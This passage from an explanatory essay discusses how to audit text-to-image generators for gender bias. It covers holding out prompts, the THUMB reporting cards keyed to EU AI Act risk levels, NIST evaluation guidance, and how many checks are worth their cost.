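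An auditor should not use the same prompts to discover a bias and to measure its size across ordinary prompts. Plitsis and colleagues evaluated the prompts they had found with new images and a second classifier, but they kept the prompts the same. An auditor could search for influential phrases using half of the occupations, then add those phrases to prompts for the other half. A skew that also appears in the second half is less likely to be a quirk of the original sentences.

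### What to report, and how much to check

In May 2026, Luna and colleagues published a reporting format called THUMB cards. A card describes where people will use the generator, how gender bias might appear there, which harms could follow, and which measurements would detect them. They give three example cards, based on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. The high-risk card covers police sketches of suspects, the limited-risk card covers media and health communication, and the minimal-risk card covers education and creative work.

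On the high-risk card, Luna and colleagues ask auditors to document the generation settings, the classifier or annotators and their known failure modes, and whether the results hold across seeds and prompt variants. For public communication, they ask for the prompts, the settings and a summary of the labels' limitations. For classroom pictures, they recommend a lightweight audit, with stricter checks if the system moves to a more serious use. They acknowledge that the framework has not yet been validated in practice.

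The cards would be more useful with numbers, because a reader can't correct a result using a known failure mode like "may misclassify some women." Auditors should add the results of their human check and how much results varied between prompt writers. They should also publish the prompts and, as Plitsis and colleagues did, the instructions that produced them.

Official guidance is moving in a similar direction, though mainly for language models. In a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models that divide the variation in benchmark results. According to Messing, they also distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents. An image auditor similarly has to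 choose whether to estimate bias for the tested prompts alone or for a wider population of prompts.

NIST has also drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmarks of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the three stages of these practices as setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Luna and colleagues reviewed documents from NIST, the engineering association IEEE and the standards body ISO, and concluded that regulators and standards provide only high-level guidance on bias audits in general.

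More checks make an audit more expensive, and auditors who face a long list of requirements may not audit at all. Lafargue and colleagues accept that their method will miss some biases, because too many false alarms could also discourage people from using it. When they tested whether men and women had the same mix of ages or skin types, their correction for classifier error changed 88 of 126 results, and 84 of those changes made the verdict more lenient. That leniency is a reasonable choice for a voluntary first check, but a poor one for certifying a generator as unbiased, because a biased generator could pass more easily.

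The most useful checks take fairly little extra work. On Messing's safety benchmark, going from one judge and one prompt wording to three of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%. In an image audit, a second classifier can label the existing images, and four prompt writers can split the original number of prompts. Three annotators can label 500 images in about two hours of combined work, which is no more than the two to four hours Plitsis and colleagues needed on a data-centre processor to search for 100 prompts.

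The amount of checking should also depend on the claim. A small hand-labelled sample may be enough to confirm a large skew, but ranking two similar generators also requires several prompt-writing models and more than one classifier. An auditor who can't do this extra checking can still publish the two shares without ranking the generators.
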